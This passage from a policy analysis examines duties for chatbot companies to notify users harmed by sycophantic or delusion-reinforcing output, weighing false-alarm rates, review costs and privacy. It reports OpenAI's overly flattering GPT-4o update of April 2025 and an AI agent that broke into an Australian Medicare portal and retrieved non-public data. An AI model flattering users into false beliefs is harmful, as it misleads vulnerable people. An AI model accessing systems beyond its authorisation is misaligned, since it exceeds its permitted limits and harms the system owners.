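Using the theory section's made-up figures for harm, notices did more good than harm only if at least about 18% of recipients were affected users. The low and medium thresholds fall short of that share. The two higher thresholds reach it, but they leave out between 30% and 50% of the people the law is meant to help.

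If each affected user had $20,000 of avoidable harm instead of $2,000, notices would be worthwhile even if only about 2% of recipients were affected, and the medium threshold would pass easily. But that assumes people in a severe crisis are as likely as others to act on a notice, which is doubtful.

The chat-log study shows this problem in a real tool. The tool flagged 133 user messages as expressing violent thoughts, and the researchers rejected 51 of those flags. If users wrote about half of all messages, the tool wrongly flagged only about one user message in 4,000, yet 38% of its flags were wrong. The users were also known to have delusions, so violent thoughts were probably more common among them than among ordinary users.

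Heavy users would be more likely to be wrongly flagged, because every message is another chance for a mistake. If one in every 4,000 messages were wrongly flagged, a user who sent 1,000 messages in a year would have more than a one-in-five chance of getting at least one wrong flag. A company could reduce this risk by acting only when a conversation had several flags.

### What human reviewers could add

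Moore and colleagues recommend using their tool only to produce broad statistics or to select messages for human review. If reviewers rejected 95% of the wrong flags at the medium threshold and kept 90% of the right ones, 53% of notices would reach an affected user, compared with 6% without review.

The number of reviewers needed depends on how many cases they have to read. With 800 million users, the medium threshold would produce 8.5 million cases. At ten minutes each, reading them would take about 850 full-time staff a year. The high threshold would require about 120. Ten minutes is very little time to read a history like those in the chat-log study, where the average user had more than 20,000 messages.

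Reviewers would disagree about some cases no matter how much time they had. When OpenAI asked psychiatrists and psychologists whether answers to people in distress were acceptable, the experts agreed 71% to 77% of the time. A company could reasonably require two reviewers to independently judge an answer harmful before it sends a notice, but it would then miss more borderline cases.

### How the letter's definition changes the calculation

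The attorneys general's definition of delusional output includes anything that makes a chatbot seem human, so it covers much more of what chatbots write. *EUDAIMONIA* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 26 models against rules that forbid, for instance, unrequested flattery, claims to have feelings, and failing to tell someone who treats the chatbot as a person that it is an AI. Grok 4.7 did best, but it broke at least one rule in response to 32% of the 969 test messages. GPT-6 Astra did so for 41%.

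The researchers chose or rewrote those messages because they were likely to cause failures, so the rates in ordinary use should be lower. But a user sends many messages, and the definition used by the attorneys general also covers plain factual errors. Suppose 30% of users get at least one output in a month that meets that definition. At the medium threshold's error rates, the company would send 277,000 notices per million users, and 97% of them would be correct.

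Broadening the definition therefore removes most false alarms, but only by making nearly every notice trivial. Even if all 700 users with signs of psychosis or mania were among the recipients, they would account for only about one notice in 400. A legislature that judged companies by the accuracy of their notices could reward the least useful notices.

### A user in distress and a user harmed by the output

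The base-rate calculation counted everyone with signs of psychosis or mania as an affected user. But someone in a manic episode may have received careful answers from the chatbot and need a doctor rather than a correction. If only one in ten of these people had received a harmful answer, there would be 70 affected users per million, and fewer than 1 in 100 notices would go to an affected user at the medium threshold's error rates.

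A search for distress would also miss users who showed none, such as someone who calmly asked about a painkiller and got the wrong dose. To find that user, the company has to check the chatbot's answer. Once it knows that the chatbot has been giving a wrong dose for a particular drug, it can search for the drug's name and the wrong number. This search should produce far fewer false alarms than a program that judges someone's state of mind. Notices about specific factual errors are therefore much more practical than notices about delusional spirals, although the spirals prompted much of the attorneys general's concern.

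Existing safety tools aren't designed for either job. *Safety Systems Watch What the Model Says, Not What the Child Says* (Egal and Taskin, 2026) examined the published categories of 17 safety classifiers, benchmarks and policies. Of the 144 categories clear enough to code, 104 described the model's output, 25 what the user was trying to do, and 15 the user's condition or the effect on the user. Llama Guard, a widely used classifier from Meta, has categories for suicide and specialist advice but none for flattery or reinforcing a false belief. Companies may have better private tools. OpenAI, for example, describes internal guides to signs of psychosis and emotional reliance.

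Egal and Taskin studied how chatbots respond when children disclose abuse, but two of their warnings also apply to notification after the fact. The classifiers they examined produce flags that trigger blocking, filtering or refusal, so a company would have to build a way to send a message in response to a flag. They also point out that telling a parent can be dangerous when the parent may be the one causing harm, which is a concern for California's SB 1119 because it sends its notices to parents.

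### Long, deleted and private conversations

A delusional spiral is hard to recognise from a few messages. A chatbot does nothing wrong by calling an idea fascinating once, but it may do serious damage by saying so every day for three months. The tool in the chat-log study read four messages at a time, which is enough to find a claim of sentience but not to see how a belief grew.

Problems also seem to become more common as conversations continue. Huang and colleagues collected 229 real conversations that began well and went wrong at a later turn. The models they tested broke more rules in these conversations than in opening replies. OpenAI reported in October 2025 that its latest models stayed over 95% reliable in a set of difficult long conversations. This improvement should reduce the number of notices needed, but it doesn't help the company find people misled by earlier models.

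The company also can't recheck a conversation it has erased. Suppose it permanently removes deleted chats after 30 days and discovers in June that its chatbot gave wrong advice in March. Users who deleted the conversation in April would get no notice, even if they were still following the advice. People may be especially likely to delete chats that embarrass them. Keeping deleted chats longer would solve this, but it would override a choice the user made for privacy.

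A less intrusive option would be to check each conversation before deletion and keep only a short record of any serious error, such as the date, the drug and the wrong dose. This would work only for errors the company already knew how to recognise when it ran the check.

Searching for affected users also intrudes on other users' privacy. To find one user in the 0.07% group, the company has to scan the conversations of about 1,400 others. If people then reviewed every flag at the medium threshold, they would read the private chats of about 8 million unaffected ChatGPT users. As a result, some users might stop confiding in the chatbot, including people it helps.

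OpenAI has already analysed real conversations to make its estimates, and Moore and colleagues note that in August 2025 the company described plans to send some conversations to human reviewers when a user might be at risk of physical harm. But an estimate needs only a sample, and a review for physical danger covers a narrow group. A general duty to notify would require searching every user's conversations for a much wider range of problems.

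### The sycophantic update of April 2025

In one well-documented case, OpenAI knew almost exactly when its chatbot had gone wrong. According to its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, on 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. The new version was noticeably more sycophantic than the previous one.

Before release, a few of OpenAI's expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but the formal evaluations looked good and the users who tried the update seemed to like it. None of the company's pre-release checks tested for sycophancy. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about a day. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back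 ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025), chief executive Sam Altman announced on X that free users had the old version back and that paying users would follow later on 29 April.

The episode shaped how people talk about sycophancy. The attorneys general's list of its effects closely follows OpenAI's account of this update, and their definition of the term shares its main phrase with Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* on the case.

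The number of people who used the faulty version is unknown. OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, mentions 500 million weekly users. That is an upper limit, since some will have used another model or not used ChatGPT on those days. OpenAI didn't estimate how many people had acted on bad advice.

The company published two fairly frank explanations within about a week. It called the launch the wrong decision and described what had probably gone wrong in training. It also admitted to communicating poorly, by not announcing the update in advance and putting too little in the release notes. It promised to explain future updates and their known limitations. Neither post mentions a message to individual users. A user who had quit a job on the chatbot's encouragement would have had to come across the news and connect it to their own conversation.

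In this case, as with a faulty batch of a product, the company could have used its records of who had used that version between 24 and 29 April to decide whom to tell, without needing a classifier. It could have sent those users a short message explaining that ChatGPT had been too ready to agree with them during that period, and asking them to get a second opinion on any important decision they had made with its help.

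Most recipients would have had nothing to reconsider. If 500 million people had each spent five seconds on the message, they would have spent about 700,000 hours in total. OpenAI could have avoided taking up most of that time by placing the message inside the conversations from those days, where users would see it if they returned to the advice. It could then have sent direct messages only to people who had discussed something serious, such as stopping a medicine.

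But a notice limited to those dates would have missed a lot of harm. In the chat-log study, 81% of the conversations where the model was known were with GPT-4o, and 12% were with GPT-5, which also flattered users and encouraged delusions. In the reports to the Human Line Project, harm most often began between April and September 2025, a period that continued long after OpenAI withdrew the update. Only 86 of the reports gave a date, and people may be more likely to report recent events, but one bad update seems unlikely to have caused most of the cases.

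OpenAI's October 2025 post on users in crisis also describes measures for future conversations, including wider access to crisis hotlines, reminders to take breaks and a system that moves sensitive conversations to safer models. It doesn't mention contacting people who had already received bad answers. OpenAI could presumably have identified some of those people, though the post's estimates may have come from a sample and so don't show that it could have identified all of them.

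### The late notice about Australia's Medicare portal

In 2026, OpenAI directly notified a government agency, not a user, about its AI's behaviour. One of its agents, a model that can carry out tasks by itself, had broken into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system, while researching medical spending. The agent retrieved non-public data, but OpenAI found no evidence that it had accessed patient records or personal information.

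The delay can be reconstructed from documents released to Australia's parliament and summarised in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization* (Smalley and Greig, 2026) gives the date of the public announcement.

| Event | Date in Australia, 2026 | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| Agent breaks into the portal | 19 June | 0 |
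| OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident | By 12 August | 54 |
| OpenAI emails Services Australia, which runs Medicare | 10 September | 83 |
| Services Australia notices the email | 11 September | 84 |
| Prime minister's office learns of the breach | About 19 September | 92 |
| Prime minister tells the public | 23 September | 96 |

The longest delay came before OpenAI knew about the breach. It found the breach only because a separate break-in, at the AI company Hugging Face, led it to search billions of past training and evaluation runs. A company can therefore search its records on a huge scale when it has a strong enough reason. But these were OpenAI's own test records, so searching them raised fewer privacy concerns than searching users' chats would.

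OpenAI then took about another month to tell anyone in Australia. It said it had wanted to investigate and give the government a full account. Officials were angry about the delay, but it was shorter than the 44-day average between discovery and notice in the US breach letters from 2014. It would have fallen just inside California's 30-day limit for breach notices if that law had applied and OpenAI had discovered the incident on 12 August. A chatbot law with the same limit might therefore allow the kind of delay that caused an outcry in Australia, though one with the GDPR's 72-hour deadline for telling a regulator would not.

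OpenAI also sent the notice to the wrong address, one meant for security tips from the public, and staff didn't see it for almost 36 hours. The email was fairly clear about what the model had done, but it presented the matter as a security vulnerability and offered a briefing. A simple duty to notify "promptly, clearly, and directly" would not have specified whom to contact. For chatbot users with accounts, a company can mostly avoid this problem by sending the notice in the app.

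OpenAI also decided for itself which incidents to disclose. Of four incidents involving Australian bodies, it judged that the one at the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare did not meet its disclosure criterion because the activity seemed consistent with public access. According to Information Age, the agent had tried and failed to get non-public medical data there. OpenAI may have been right that no harm resulted, but a risk-of-harm threshold in a chatbot law would leave the same kind of decision to the company.

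The public reaction put far more pressure on the company than the private email did. After the prime minister spoke, OpenAI published an apology, *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), and sent its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, to a parliamentary inquiry. Kwon promised immediate notice of future breaches and a review of agent testing going back to November 2025 (Pearlman, 2026, *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*). This fits the evidence from data breaches that publicity matters more than private letters. However, OpenAI introduced some of its new safeguards in response to the Hugging Face break-in, so the Australian outcry doesn't explain all of them.

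Kwon told the inquiry that OpenAI would support mandatory reporting of breaches. Such reporting wouldn't cover notices to users about harmful answers, but his lesson that "it is better to inform, even with partial information" could apply to them too. It supports sending an early first message about a wrong drug dose, as carmakers do when a repair isn't ready. Partial information is riskier for someone in a delusional spiral, who may fill the gaps with the delusion.
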